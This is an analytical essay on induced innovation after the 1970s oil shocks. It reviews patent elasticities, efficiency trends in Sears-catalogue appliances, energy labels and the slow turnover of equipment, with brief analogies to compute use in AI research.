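The 2003 summary also gives a mean lag of 3.71 years and a median lag of 4.86 years, and the handbook chapter by Popp and colleagues repeats both figures, but the labels appear to be swapped. With L at 0.829, the formulas give a median of 3.7 years and a mean of about 4.85. A coefficient of 0.8294, which rounds to 0.829, gives a median of exactly 3.71 and a mean of exactly 4.86. Both publications attribute the estimates to the 2002 article, so the mistake may have begun there or in the 2003 summary. It has little effect on Popp's conclusion that more than half of the response arrives within five years, since half arrives before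 the end of the fourth year.

Popp calls this a quick response, and it is for a national research effort, but the total effect is modest. At an elasticity of 0.354, energy prices would have to rise sevenfold to double energy's share of patents.

Patenting increased much more than price elasticities of this size imply. In the 1999 draft, which has a higher elasticity, Popp calculates that rising prices added 5.2 percent a year to energy patents at the height of the crisis, from 1974 to 1980. Over seven years that compounds to a little over 40 percent, but the count for all 22 groups more than doubled between 1972 and 1978, while overall patenting declined. Part of the difference arises because the regression gives a technology with ten patents a year as much weight as one with 400, and solar energy is only one group among many. The regression also attributes some of the increase to useful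 knowledge and federal research money. The elasticity of 0.354 therefore describes a typical energy technology at a given state of knowledge, and a young field with many untried ideas can respond many times more strongly.

### Why patenting peaked before prices

Solar patents began to fall in 1978, before the second oil shock, and kept falling as prices rose to their peak in 1981. Total patents across all 22 groups fell by 19 percent between 1978 and 1981. If the returns to energy research had stayed the same, inventors should have kept patenting at a high rate while prices rose.

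Popp's explanation is diminishing returns. Inventors worked on the most promising ideas first, and each improvement made the next one harder to find. The citation scores fit this account, trending downward in most of the 12 technologies with enough patents to estimate them. This means later inventors found newer patents less useful than older ones. The scores also changed by an average of 26 percent from year to year, enough to change patenting by 6.8 percent, while price changes in an average year changed it by only 3.4 percent.

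The decline varied by field, and scores for fuel cells and continuous casting peaked around 1980. Inventors had patented heavily in such fields during the 1960s and seem to have used up the good ideas by the early 1970s, before new discoveries made the work promising again. This may be another reason the 1973 shock had so little effect on these fields.

There are other possible reasons for the early peak. One is that federal support for energy research fell sharply after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, but patenting had begun to fall under Jimmy Carter, when that support was strongest. Popp also estimates that it took more than $100 million of additional federal spending to induce one new private patent. Another possible reason is that early patents may have blocked later ones by giving their owners legal control over the best approaches. To an inventor, this legal barrier would feel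 much like technical diminishing returns.

The citation scores may also exaggerate the decline. Suppose a new solar patent cites about five earlier solar patents, no matter how many exist. If the number of earlier patents doubles, the chance that any one of them is cited falls by half. A boom in patenting can therefore lower the scores even if the patents are just as useful as before. Popp adjusts for changes in citation habits over time and for differences between technologies, but it is unclear whether these adjustments correct for this crowding. The timing is stronger evidence of diminishing returns, because solar patents fell for several years while the incentive to invent was growing.

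The long-run elasticity is easy to misread because it assumes that existing knowledge stays equally useful. Under that assumption, a lasting price increase permanently raises the flow of energy patents. In practice the usefulness of knowledge changed, and Popp expects the burst of patenting after a price rise to be short-lived. Energy patents rose from about 1.5 percent of successful domestic applications in 1971 to 2.4 percent in 1985. The shocks redirected invention for well over a decade, but by 1990, after oil prices had collapsed, the share had fallen to 1.3 percent.

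The effort still had value because the inventions remained available after inventors had moved on to other work. Popp estimates that induced innovation accounts for about a third of the change in energy use that follows a price change.

### Ideas taken off the shelf

Solar patents had increased tenfold by 1974, which left little time after the 1973 shock to start a research programme and get results. Inventors do file early in a project, but Popp suspects that many also had the ideas before the shock.

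Patenting responds differently to energy prices in supply and demand technologies. For demand technologies, the 1999 draft estimates that the elasticity of patenting is 0.801 with respect to the current year's energy price and 0.268 with respect to the previous year's. For supply technologies, the figures are 1.080 and −0.887. Taken literally, a lasting 10 percent price increase raises supply patents by about 11 percent in the first year, and most of that increase disappears in the second.

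Heat exchangers and most other demand technologies were in wide use before 1973, so improving them usually required new research. Many supply technologies, by contrast, had never been profitable. Engineers may have known how to build a solar heater or turn coal into liquid fuel well before the embargo, but had no reason to bring the designs to market while oil was cheap. When prices rose, they could patent these designs with little further work, and patenting would fall back once they had run out of them.

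A patent has to cover something new, so inventors could not file designs that others had already published. Any older ideas they patented after the shocks must have been private ones that nobody had thought worth an application fee, or minor adaptations of published ones. Popp considers it likely that inventors drew on older ideas but does not test this directly, and patent records do not show when an inventor first had an idea.

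The two supply coefficients are also less reliable than they look, because energy prices in neighbouring years are similar, and a regression with two similar variables often gives one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one. The sum of the two coefficients, 0.193, is more reliable than either. The yearly counts are better evidence for Popp's reading, because solar patents jumped almost at once. But solar patents then kept rising until 1977, which suggests that by the middle of the decade they came mainly from new research rather than stored ideas.

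AI researchers also have a stock of unused methods for saving compute, some published and others tried privately. They have left these methods unused because they are troublesome and chips were affordable. A shortage of compute for experiments could bring them into use quickly. That response would look impressive in its first year or two, but it would be a poor guide to how fast researchers can find new methods afterward.

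### How much depends on the model

The elasticity of 0.354 is the most widely quoted number in this literature, but it depends heavily on how the regression represents time and knowledge. The 1999 draft used the same kind of patent data but included only the current and previous year's energy prices. The elasticities for those two prices, 0.125 and 0.462, sum to 0.587.

The two versions differ in the speed of the response as well as its size. In the draft, the whole response arrives within two years, because the model allows no later effect. After two years, the model with the geometric lag reaches an elasticity of only 0.11, less than a fifth as much. For most technologies in the draft, patent counts correlate most strongly with current prices and less strongly with prices from one or two years earlier. These simple correlations seem to favour the fast response, but diminishing returns would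 produce the same pattern, since patents fell when prices had recently been high.

The draft also includes regressions without the citation scores. Popp left out any measure of research productivity in one set. In another, he used a simple time trend, which assumes that research gets steadily harder or easier.

| How the regression treats knowledge | All technologies | Supply | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
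| Citation scores | 0.587 | 0.193 | 1.069 |
| No measure | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.112 |
| Time trend only | 1.437 | 1.984 | −2.596 |

*Sums of the elasticities for the current and previous year's prices in the 1999 draft. The first row uses a time trend for technologies with too few patents to estimate a score.*

In regressions with a time trend, higher energy prices appear to reduce patents for saving energy by an implausibly large amount. The 2003 summary reports that the price elasticity in the later work also turned negative when a time trend replaced the knowledge stocks. Popp's explanation is that returns fall fastest when inventors are busiest, which is also when prices are high. A steady trend cannot capture this, so the estimated effect of price includes the effect of falling returns. The time-trend regressions also fit the data much worse than those with citation scores.

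This is a good argument against the time trend. It is weaker support for the value of 0.354, because the estimate then depends on citations correctly measuring how useful knowledge is. If crowding makes the scores fall too much during a boom, the regression will attribute too much of the later decline to diminishing returns and overstate the effect of prices.

In the draft, Popp estimates first-year elasticities of 0.8 or more for both supply and demand technologies when he treats them separately, but only 0.125 when he pools them. Pooling forces technologies with very different responses to knowledge and time to share the same coefficients, which probably distorts the price effects.

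All the technologies also faced much the same national energy prices, which rose in two steps and then fell, so the 340 observations (17 groups over 20 years) contain only one price history. The draft's t-statistics, some above 70, imply far more certainty than one price history can support. Popp's method also estimates how errors are correlated across groups, and with barely more years than groups, it tends to produce standard errors that are much too small. The direction of the effect is well supported because so many technologies responded after 1973, but the elasticity is hardly reliable to two decimal places.

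### Fuel-saving car patents

In *Fueling the Innovative Process*, Crabb and Johnson (2007) tried to get around the shortage of price history by using monthly instead of annual data. They measured US patents for fuel-efficient car technology as a share of all patents from 1980 to 1999, and related this share to the price of domestic crude oil, interest rates, unemployment and a stock of earlier car patents. Their definition of fuel-efficient technology includes the entire patent class for internal combustion engines, so it must include engine parts that save no fuel.

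Crabb and Johnson acknowledge that patents and oil prices show no obvious connection when plotted against each other. Expensive oil gives carmakers a reason to invent, but it also hurts car sales, which leaves less money for research. After controlling for the state of the economy, Crabb and Johnson found a positive price coefficient of 0.322.

The model uses the price of oil in dollars per gallon rather than its logarithm, so the coefficient of 0.322 is not an elasticity. Crabb and Johnson calculate that a rise of five dollars a barrel, or 12 cents a gallon, immediately increases fuel-saving patents by 9 percent and has many times that effect over the following months. Multiplying 0.322 by 0.12 gives 0.039, which is a 4 percent increase if the model uses the natural logarithm of patents and 9 percent if it uses the base-10 logarithm. They seem to have used base 10.

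Even then, 9 percent is probably close to the total effect rather than the immediate one, because their equation already scales the coefficient to include delayed effects. That would make the long-run elasticity at the average oil price roughly 0.5, or 0.2 if the logarithms were natural after all. If 9 percent were only the first month's effect, a price rise of 12 cents would eventually more than double the share of fuel-saving patents, and some connection should have been visible in the plotted data.

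The response is also much faster than in Popp's work. The monthly adjustment coefficient of 0.908 implies a median lag of about seven months, compared with Popp's 3.7 years. But Crabb and Johnson assumed that inventors ignore prices more than 24 months old, so they could not have found a lag of several years even if there was one. Still, car companies had large engineering departments already working on engines, so it would not be surprising if they did respond faster than inventors in solar energy or coal liquefaction.

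Crabb and Johnson found that a larger stock of earlier car patents reduced new patenting, whereas Popp found that useful knowledge increased it. Crabb and Johnson suggest that the car industry was running out of improvements, or that existing patents were blocking new ones. Engines had been in mass production for most of a century by 1980, so either explanation is plausible.

The published version, *Fueling Innovation* (Crabb and Johnson, 2010), reports that both main parts of the fuel price, the cost of acquiring oil and the retail markup, strongly affected later patenting. It finds no evidence that US fuel-economy standards for cars affected patenting.

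A more basic weakness is that oil prices move together with many other things in a national economy. Philippe Aghion and co-authors (2016) addressed this by comparing individual companies in the car industry around the world. Fuel taxes differ between countries, and companies sell in different markets, so a tax increase in one country affects some companies more than others. According to *The Impact of Energy Prices on Green Innovation* (Ley, Stucki and Woerter, 2016), an earlier version of this study covered patents from 1978 to 2007 and found that higher fuel prices led to more patents for clean technology, such as electric cars. Changes in fuel taxes alone had a similar effect. The response was stronger in companies with many earlier patents for conventional engines.

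That last result matters for how quickly an industry can switch technologies. The companies most committed to the old technology may not be the slowest to leave it, because they have the most to lose when fuel becomes expensive and have engineers they can reassign.

### Green patents in 18 countries

Ley and colleagues asked whether these results hold outside the United States and the car industry. They used data on 10 manufacturing industries in 18 rich countries from 1980 to 2009. These countries produced more than 95 percent of the world's green inventions, which include pollution control and waste management as well as renewable energy and energy efficiency. They counted only inventions with at least one international patent application, whose expense filters out many trivial ideas.

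Each industry has its own energy price, based on how much electricity, heating oil and natural gas it uses, so industries can be compared within the same country and year. This comparison removes the effect of events that affect all of a country's industries together, such as new research subsidies or a recession. Popp could not make this comparison with a single set of national prices.

Ley and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in energy prices, averaged over the previous five years, raised the number of green inventions by 3.4 percent, an elasticity of roughly 0.34. This is very close to Popp's 0.354, but some of the agreement must be luck, because the two studies measured different inventions over different periods and Ley and colleagues' model has no comparable long-run effect.

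The ratio of green to other inventions rose by 4.8 percent. The number of green inventions rose by a smaller percentage, so the number of other inventions must have fallen, by a little over 1 percent. That fall accounts for somewhat less than a third of the shift toward green invention, and the increase in green inventions accounts for the rest.

Because the design removes everything that affects a whole country at once, it cannot measure the response to a national energy shock that hits all industries equally, like the one in 1973. It measures only the effect of one industry's energy becoming more expensive relative to another's. Also, almost half of all green inventions come from machinery makers, who often sell their efficient machines to other industries. Their customers' energy bills probably matter more to them than their own, so the estimate may be too low.

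| Source | Patents | Long-run elasticity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popp, 2002 | US, 11 energy technologies | 0.354 | Half within 3.7 years |
| Popp, 1999 draft | US, 22 energy technologies in 17 groups | 0.587 | All within two years, by assumption |
| Crabb and Johnson, 2007 draft | US, fuel-saving car technology | About 0.5, or 0.2 with natural logarithms | Half within about 7 months; prices older than 24 months excluded |
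| Ley and colleagues | 18 countries, green inventions | About 0.34 | Stronger at longer lags |

*The figure for Ley and colleagues is the response to average prices over five years. The figures for Crabb and Johnson apply at the average oil price of their period.*

The estimates agree more on the size of the response than on its speed. All the elasticities are well below one, but the lags range from months to years, and two of the four lag estimates come from models that rule out a slow response. Ley and colleagues tested energy prices from two to five years earlier and found a larger effect at longer lags, which supports a response over years. Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2026), in *Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies*, also found that the response strengthens over time for minerals such as those used in batteries.

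Energy prices are only one influence on these patents. Energy-related patents grew as a share of all patents in the United States, Japan and Europe through much of the 1990s, while energy was getting cheaper. Green inventions worldwide rose sharply from 1995, several years before energy prices began rising again. Environmental policy, public concern and scientific progress can all redirect inventors without a price shock, so a study that starts or ends in such a period may overstate or understate the effect of prices.

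## Air conditioners and water heaters in the Sears catalogue, 1958 to 1993

Energy patents rose quickly after 1973, but patent counts do not show whether people could soon buy products that used less energy. *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999) therefore examines the products themselves, using data on home appliances from 36 years of mail-order catalogues from the American retailer Sears, Roebuck.

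Their data cover 735 room air conditioners from 1958 to 1993, 275 central air conditioners from 1967 to 1988, and 415 gas water heaters from 1962 to 1993. A room air conditioner sits in a window or wall, while a central one cools the whole house. For each model, they recorded the price, capacity, energy use, and features such as fan speeds or tank size. Customers paid the catalogue prices except during occasional sales, whereas shops often discounted makers' list prices.

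An air conditioner's efficiency is the heat it removes per hour, in British thermal units (Btu), for each watt of power it draws. The average room air conditioner in the catalogue improved from 5.9 in 1958 to 9.0 in 1993, and the average central one from 6.4 in 1967 to 10.8 in 1988. Water heaters improved by only about 12 percent in three decades.

Appliance owners faced a much milder price shock than buyers of crude oil. Relative to what makers paid for labour, materials and equipment, electricity cost 24 percent more in 1993 than in 1973, and natural gas cost 69 percent more. Both were even more expensive in the mid-1980s.

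### A curve of possible designs

In any given year, makers can build a cheap model that uses a lot of energy or a more expensive one that uses less. Newell and colleagues estimated this trade-off as a curve:

ln k = α + β₁ ln f + β₂ ln c

In this equation, k is the cost of the product, f is the energy it uses while running, and c is its capacity. Production costs could not be observed, so k is estimated by dividing each catalogue price by an index of the makers' input prices. The slope β₁ is negative because reducing a product's energy use raises its cost. In 1975, cutting energy use by 10 percent raised the cost of a room air conditioner by about 4 percent, a central air conditioner by 12 percent and a water heater by 40 percent.

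*Voluntary Labeling Program for Household Appliances and Equipment to Effect Energy Conservation* (McGuire and Vadelund, 1975) reproduces a 1974 government brochure that compares two room air conditioners, each of which removes 8,000 Btu an hour. One draws 1,380 watts, for an efficiency of 5.8. The other draws 860 watts, for an efficiency of 9.3, and costs $60 more. On the 1975 curve, this reduction in power raises the cost by about 20 percent, since (860/1,380)^−0.387 ≈ 1.20. The $60 difference therefore fits the curve if the cheaper model costs about $300.

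Starting from the $300 model, the typical air conditioner can come to use less energy in three ways:

- The whole curve moves inward, so makers can build every model more cheaply and with lower energy use. An improvement of 10 percent gives a model that costs $270 and draws 1,242 watts.
- The curve tilts, so saving energy adds less to the cost. The 860-watt model might then cost only $40 more than the 1,380-watt one.
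- The curve stays where it is, and makers choose another point on it. They drop the 1,380-watt model and sell the 860-watt one.

Newell and colleagues call these overall technological change, directional technological change and model substitution, and count all three as innovation, even though model substitution may involve no new technology.

Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory drew a similar curve by working out what better parts would cost. Papadopoulos and Berger (1978), in *Energy and Cost Analysis of Room Air Conditioners*, started with an 8,000-Btu unit with an efficiency of 6.3 and improved its compressor, fan and heat exchangers. The first 30 percent gain in efficiency added 8 percent to the price. The Sears curve implies about 11 percent for the same gain, which is close given how different the two methods are.

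The best point on the curve depends on the buyer. The brochure's savings are based on electricity at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour and 1,400 hours of use a year, which is typical of Dallas. The efficient model saves $21.84 a year there, so it repays the extra $60 in less than three years. In Boston, where people used an air conditioner for about 200 hours a year, it would save $3.12 a year and take 19 years to repay the $60. If electricity becomes 24 percent more expensive, these times fall to 2.2 and 15.5 years, which might change the decision of a buyer whose hours of use are between those of Boston and Dallas.

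When a buyer minimises the total cost of buying and running an appliance, a 1 percent rise in the energy price lowers the energy use of the model they choose by 1/(1 − β₁) percent. With the 1975 slopes, this is about 0.7 percent for room air conditioners, 0.45 percent for central air conditioners and 0.2 percent for water heaters. Even fully informed buyers would therefore respond much less to a rise in the gas price when choosing a water heater than to the same percentage rise in the electricity price when choosing an air conditioner.

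### How energy prices changed the curve

The curve moved inward a long way. In a working-paper version with the same title, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998) estimate that technological change halved the total cost of buying and running an air conditioner and cut that of a water heater by about a fifth. Energy prices had no clear effect on how fast the curve moved.

For room air conditioners, a 10 percent rise in the electricity price reduced the size of the slope, which was about 0.4, by roughly 0.04. In the brochure's example, the 24 percent rise in electricity prices would have cut the extra cost of the efficient model from $60 to about $47. The estimate for central air conditioners is in the same direction but less certain, which makes sense because the two kinds of air conditioner share much of their technology. There is no sign of an effect for water heaters.

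Hicks assumed that autonomous invention is neutral over the long run, but early in this period it was biased against saving energy, because purchase costs were falling faster than running costs. Between 1960 and 1980, the average room air conditioner in the catalogue became much cheaper but only slightly more efficient. Over the next decade, its efficiency improved greatly while its price fell only slightly.

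Catalogue prices also include the profits of Sears and its suppliers, which Newell and colleagues had to assume were a constant percentage of cost. Dale, Antinori and colleagues (2002) question this assumption in *Retrospective Evaluation of Declining Price for Energy Efficient Appliances*, which uses the same air conditioner data. For small room air conditioners, the price of one more unit of efficiency fell from $32 in 1974–1987 to about $9 in 1987–1993, in 2001 dollars, although the second figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They argue that efficient models became cheaper partly because makers produced more of them and sellers marked them up less. Some of the tilt may therefore reflect mass production and competition rather than better designs.

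### The time needed for redesign

Newell and colleagues assumed that the curve depends on energy prices three years earlier; they did not measure how quickly it responded. They based this lag on a 1980 government study, which found that major redesign and retooling to save energy took one and a half to two years for a single model and longer for an entire product line. A typical cycle for introducing new models could therefore last three years or more.

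Makers of room air conditioners recently had a similar amount of time. The Department of Energy published new efficiency standards in *Energy Conservation Program* (2023) on 26 May 2023, and makers had until 26 May 2026 to comply, according to the rules summary *Room Air Conditioners*. For larger units, the standards effectively require variable-speed compressors. A legal deadline also depends on politics, so it is only a rough guide to how long engineers need.

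Newell and colleagues used three standard statistical criteria to choose how long prices could affect the average efficiency of the models on sale. All three supported effects lasting up to five years for room air conditioners, one year for central ones and three years for water heaters. The table shows the sum of the yearly effects. A value of 1 means that average efficiency changed by as much as cost-minimising buyers would want.

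| Years after the price change | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same year | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.39 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.27 | | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.01 | | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.59 | | |
| 5 | 1.18 | | |

*Cumulative responses calculated from the yearly estimates of Newell and colleagues. The figures for room air conditioners and water heaters apply to the period after energy labels.*

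Room air conditioners hardly changed for two years, and most of the response came in the third, about as long as it would take to redesign a product line. The yearly estimates have standard errors of around 0.2 to 0.3, so the apparent reversal in the fourth year may be noise.

Central air conditioners responded fully to the price change within a year, which is too fast for most redesigns. Manufacturers may have had efficient designs ready, or Sears may simply have listed different models. The estimate uses only 21 yearly observations, so it could also be partly due to chance.

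Other evidence also suggests that the selection on sale can change within a year. McGuire and Vadelund report that the average efficiency of all available 115-volt window air conditioners rose by 6.5 percent between January 1974 and January 1975. They partly credit a new voluntary labelling programme, but the oil embargo had also begun only three months before January 1974. Makers could hardly have redesigned and retooled many models in that time, but they could much more easily have stopped selling the least efficient ones.

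### How much of the gain came from prices

Newell and colleagues estimated the total effect of energy prices by using their equations to simulate average efficiency since 1973, first with actual prices and then with prices fixed at their 1973 level. The difference between the two simulations is the change in efficiency induced by prices. They estimated the effect of federal efficiency standards in the same way and called the remaining change autonomous.

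| | Room air conditioners, to 1993 | Central air conditioners, to 1988 | Gas water heaters, to 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain since 1973 | 29.7% (4.5) | 58.9% (3.5) | 11.2% (2.4) |
| Price-induced | 8.2 (5.0) | 16.1 (5.0) | 5.1 (2.4) |
| Share of total gain | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| Standards-induced | 7.1 (3.1) | not estimated | 7.6 (1.8) |
| Share of total gain | 24% | | 68% |
| Autonomous | 12.7 (2.7) | 36.8 (3.7) | −1.1 (1.9) |
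| Share of total gain | 43% | 62% | −10% |

*Estimates by Newell and colleagues. Gains are in percentage points of the 1973 level, with standard errors in brackets. The parts do not add up exactly because the model is nonlinear.*

For room air conditioners, the price-induced gain is 8.2 points with a standard error of 5.0. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 18 points, so prices may have had no effect on average efficiency. The estimates for central air conditioners and water heaters are clearer, although the interval for water heaters begins just above zero.

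An 8.2 percent gain after a 24 percent rise in electricity prices implies an elasticity of roughly 0.35 for room air conditioners. Popp's figure for patents is about the same, but it measures something different, and the air conditioner figure is very uncertain. The elasticity is 0.7 to 0.8 for central air conditioners and below 0.1 for water heaters, because the total gain in water heaters was small and gas had become 69 percent more expensive. Water heaters that save gas are expensive to make, so makers had little reason to offer them. Prices still account for a larger share of the gain in water heaters than in either kind of air conditioner.

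A 1987 federal law set minimum efficiency standards for room air conditioners and water heaters from 1990. Newell and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved about 2 percentage points a year faster while makers were preparing for the standards. Most of this effect seems to have come from inefficient models disappearing. The standards for central air conditioners took effect after the data end.

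Some of the autonomous part probably came from regulations that the study left out. Nadel and Goldstein (1996) report in *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards* that California gave a state commission the power to set standards in 1974, and that the federal government set voluntary targets the following year. By 1986, five other states had standards for at least one product. California's standards also affected what manufacturers sold elsewhere. Dale and colleagues found in the Sears data that almost all room air conditioners with an efficiency below 7.5, and almost all central ones below 9.0, had disappeared by 1986, a year before the federal law.

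State regulation could also have inflated the price-induced part. States tightened their rules while energy was expensive, so some of the apparent effect of prices may be the effect of those rules. The estimate for air conditioners could therefore be further off than the published standard errors suggest, since those are valid only if the model includes the right influences.

### Energy labels

Energy prices can influence a buyer's choice only if the buyer has some idea how much energy each model uses. From 19 May 1980, American law required makers to show this on a label (Federal Register, 1994), and Sears printed the label information in its catalogue. Newell and colleagues estimated separate price responses before and after labelling.

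| | Before labels | After labels |
|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 0.00 (0.63) | 1.18 (0.39) |
| Gas water heaters | 0.33 (0.53) | 0.58 (0.28) |
| Central air conditioners | 1.39 (0.42) | no data |

*Total price responses from Newell and colleagues, with standard errors in brackets. A value of 1 is the response that cost-minimising buyers would want.*

For room air conditioners, the response was close to zero before labels and close to its predicted value of 1 afterwards. This is probably because, without labels, shoppers could not easily tell an 860-watt model from a 1,380-watt one, so makers gained little by offering the 860-watt model. *Energy Conservation in Home Appliances Through Comparison Shopping* (Goldstein and Rosenfeld, 1978) describes a market like this, in which the energy use of major appliances varied by a factor of about two, with little relation to purchase price,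 and shops seldom displayed energy labels.

Something similar could happen with experiment compute. Its shadow price in an AI laboratory may be very high, but researchers who never see how much compute their runs use, or which other experiments have to wait, have little reason to look for a design that uses less.

The increase from 0 to 1.18 is uncertain. With a standard error of 0.63, the response before labels could have been anywhere from −1.2 to 1.2. If the errors for the two periods are independent, the difference between the estimates is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference is even smaller for water heaters. Newell and colleagues date the change for water heaters to 1977, three years before the labels became compulsory, and don't explain why.

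Newell and colleagues checked whether something other than labels had changed around 1980. Central air conditioners needed no labels until 1988, so if labels were the cause, their price response should not have changed in 1981. It rose slightly, but by too little to be statistically significant. This supports the labelling explanation, but central air conditioners also had a strong price response without any compulsory labels. Newell and colleagues suggest that people may look more carefully into running costs before such a large purchase, in which case they could get the information they need without a label.

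Labels were also in use before 1980. McGuire and Vadelund describe a voluntary programme in which 24 companies, including Sears, had agreed to use labels by the end of 1974. Together these companies accounted for an estimated 95 percent of American room air conditioner sales. Goldstein and Rosenfeld's observation suggests that many of these labels never reached the shop floor or did not stay there. The 1980 rule may have mattered because it made the information hard to miss.

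The market appears to have been already changing before 1980. The average efficiency of room air conditioners sold in the United States rose 17 percent, from 5.98 in 1972 to 7.02 in 1980, according to the Buildings Energy Data Book's *Room Air Conditioner Capacities and Energy Efficiencies* (2012). The cause could have been energy prices, voluntary labels, state standards or ordinary technical progress, but not compulsory labels.

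### One retailer's average

Sears was only one retailer and may have changed its selection sooner or later than other shops, although Newell and colleagues argue that the models it sold covered the range available on the market. A catalogue also makes models easier to compare than a showroom does, since they are all on nearby pages.

The catalogue averages count every model equally, however many customers bought it. If Sears lists one efficient and one inefficient model, the average is the same whether the efficient one makes up 10 or 90 percent of sales. In the early 1970s, the catalogue average seems to have been well above the average for units sold. The catalogue average of 9.0 in 1993 and the estimated gain of 29.7 percent imply an average of about 6.9 in 1973, compared with 5.98 for units sold nationwide in 1972. By the early 1990s, the two averages were almost equal, so the average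 air conditioner that Americans bought had improved by about 50 percent, far more than the average model in the catalogue.

One possible reason is that buyers in the early 1970s mostly chose the less efficient models and later switched to more efficient ones. Another is that Sears already sold more efficient air conditioners than its competitors. If buyers did change their choices, the catalogue data leave out much of the response to energy prices.

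Average efficiency can also rise without any new technology, as it does when a maker drops its least efficient models. Cohen, Glachant and Söderberg (2017) examined this in *The Impact of Energy Prices on Product Innovation*, using data on refrigerators sold in Britain between 2002 and 2007. They knew when each model entered and left the market, so they could estimate how electricity prices affected the chance that it was on sale. Only 44 percent of the models available in one year were still available the next.

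Cohen and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in the electricity price reduced the average energy use of the models on sale by 2 percent. Dropping inefficient models contributed more than launching efficient ones, and much of the reduction came from smaller freezer compartments. Newell and colleagues would not have counted a smaller freezer as a gain in efficiency, because they compare models of the same capacity. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the development of better technology does not respond strongly to energy prices.

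Makers could also have improved room air conditioners considerably without new inventions. In *Opportunities for Improving the Energy-Efficiency of Window-Type Room Air Conditioners*, Rosenquist (1996) calculated that makers could raise the most popular types to an efficiency of 10.0 with commonly used parts and no larger casing. The legal minimum was then between 8.0 and 9.0. The average unit sold reached 10.0 only around 2006, according to the Buildings Energy Data Book, while the best model on the market was at 12.0 in both 1995 and 2010.

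## US energy use after 1973: from new designs to lower consumption

US energy use responded to the oil shocks more slowly than patents or new models did. An efficient air conditioner in the Sears catalogue saved electricity only after someone bought it, and many households kept their old one until it broke.

Before 1973, the US used about 20,000 Btu of energy per dollar of output (in 1990 prices), a ratio called energy intensity. According to *The Effect of New Technology on Energy Consumption* (Popp, 1998), energy intensity fell from 1974 to 1986 and then levelled out at 13,000 to 14,000 Btu, about a third lower. It was still falling years after energy patents had peaked. The economy kept growing, so total energy use did not fall by a third. Total energy use had grown in step with output until the 1970s, but grew much more slowly afterwards.

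Induced innovation is only one possible reason for the decline in US energy intensity. Firms may have switched to known methods that need less energy, or the economy may have shifted toward services. *Explaining Long Run Changes in the Energy Intensity of the US Economy* criticizes some authors for having "casually attributed" the decline to innovation induced by energy prices.

### Replacing old machines

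Once a machine is built, the energy it needs is largely fixed. Its owner can run it less or maintain it better, but a furnace designed for cheap fuel will burn a lot of fuel until it is scrapped. Economists call this putty-clay technology because a buyer can choose among many designs before the purchase, when it is soft like putty, but afterwards it is hard like fired clay.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 identical machines when energy prices jump. Every new machine from that day on uses 30 percent less energy than the old ones. Each year, 8 percent of the remaining old machines wear out.

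| Years after the price rise | Old machines replaced | Fall in energy use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | 57% | 17% |
| 20 | 81% | 24% |
| 40 | 96% | 29% |

Under the geometric lag with L at 0.92, half of the saving arrives after 8.3 years. If every machine instead lasted exactly 12.5 years, half would arrive after about six years and all of it after 12.5.

This example assumes that the efficient machine is on sale from the first day. If it first has to be invented or designed, that takes additional time. Popp estimated that half of the patent response took 3.7 years, and Newell and colleagues allowed three years for redesigning appliances.

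Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks (2019), in *Short- and Long-Run Dynamics of Energy Demand*, built this delay into a model of a whole economy. Firms choose between energy-saving and capital-saving equipment when they buy it and cannot change it later. After a lasting price rise, the share of the long-run response that has arrived after t years is

1 − e^(−(δ + g)t)

where δ is the rate at which equipment wears out and g is the growth rate of the economy. Growth matters because new factories make the old ones a smaller part of the total. For rich countries they use 6 percent for δ and 2 percent for g, which add up to the 8 percent in the example. Half of the response then takes more than eight years, 80 percent takes 20 years and 95 percent takes 37. With growth of 7 percent, as in China and India, half takes about five years.

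The eight years are calculated from the model using the two rates, which come from data. Nobody has measured this figure after a real price shock. In a variant of the model where energy use is tied to something scarce that does not wear out, such as land, the speed of the response depends only on the growth rate. At 2 percent growth, half of the response takes 35 years.

The model also assumes the price rise is small. After a very large one, owners would shut down their oldest machines early, and energy use would drop at once. This probably happened to some extent after 1973. Owners can also sometimes modify the machines they already have, as the Lancashire mills did with their carding machines.

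This delay should be much shorter for AI experiments. A researcher who learns of a way to test an idea with less compute can often use it on the same chips the next day.

### From patents to energy savings

To find out how much energy new inventions saved, Popp matched energy patents to the industries that used them. The published study, *The effect of new technology on energy consumption* (2001), covers 13 energy-intensive industries. The 1998 draft describes the method in more detail and uses industry data from 1959 to 1991.

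Popp used Canadian patent records to divide American patents among industries, because Canadian patents recorded which industry would use the invention and American ones do not. For example, he allocated 76 percent of the patents in one class on aluminium production to the aluminium industry.

Popp then turned each industry's patents into a stock of knowledge:

K = Σ e^(−β₁s) × (1 − e^(−β₂(s + 1))) × PAT(s)

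Here PAT(s) is the number of patents from s years ago. The first factor shrinks with age at the decay rate β₁, as newer inventions make old ones obsolete. The second grows at a speed set by the diffusion rate β₂, as more firms adopt the invention. In the draft, the median rates across industries are 0.22 for decay and 0.03 for diffusion. At those rates, a patent has about half its maximum effect in the year of application, reaches the maximum three years later, and falls back to half after about ten years. In slow-moving industries such as copper and steel foundries, the peak comes much later.

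Popp then estimated how an industry's energy use depends on its stock of knowledge and the price of energy. With knowledge held constant, the price effect measures only substitution, such as using more labour and less energy with known methods. Popp calculated the effect of induced innovation by multiplying the effect of prices on patents by the effect of patents on energy use.

The published study attributes two-thirds of the change in energy use after a price change to substitution and one-third to induced innovation. If a price rise cuts energy use by 6 percent, 4 percentage points come from substitution and 2 from new technology. Both parts are estimated from data, though the innovation part is the product of two uncertain estimates.

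The one-third share must depend on how much time has passed, since substitution starts sooner than invention. In the later summary, Popp calls the breakdown short-run. The draft puts innovation's share at only 2 to 10 percent soon after the price change in six of the eight industries examined. In its simulation of a lasting 10 percent energy tax, innovation overtakes substitution within five to ten years in most industries, as inventions accumulate.

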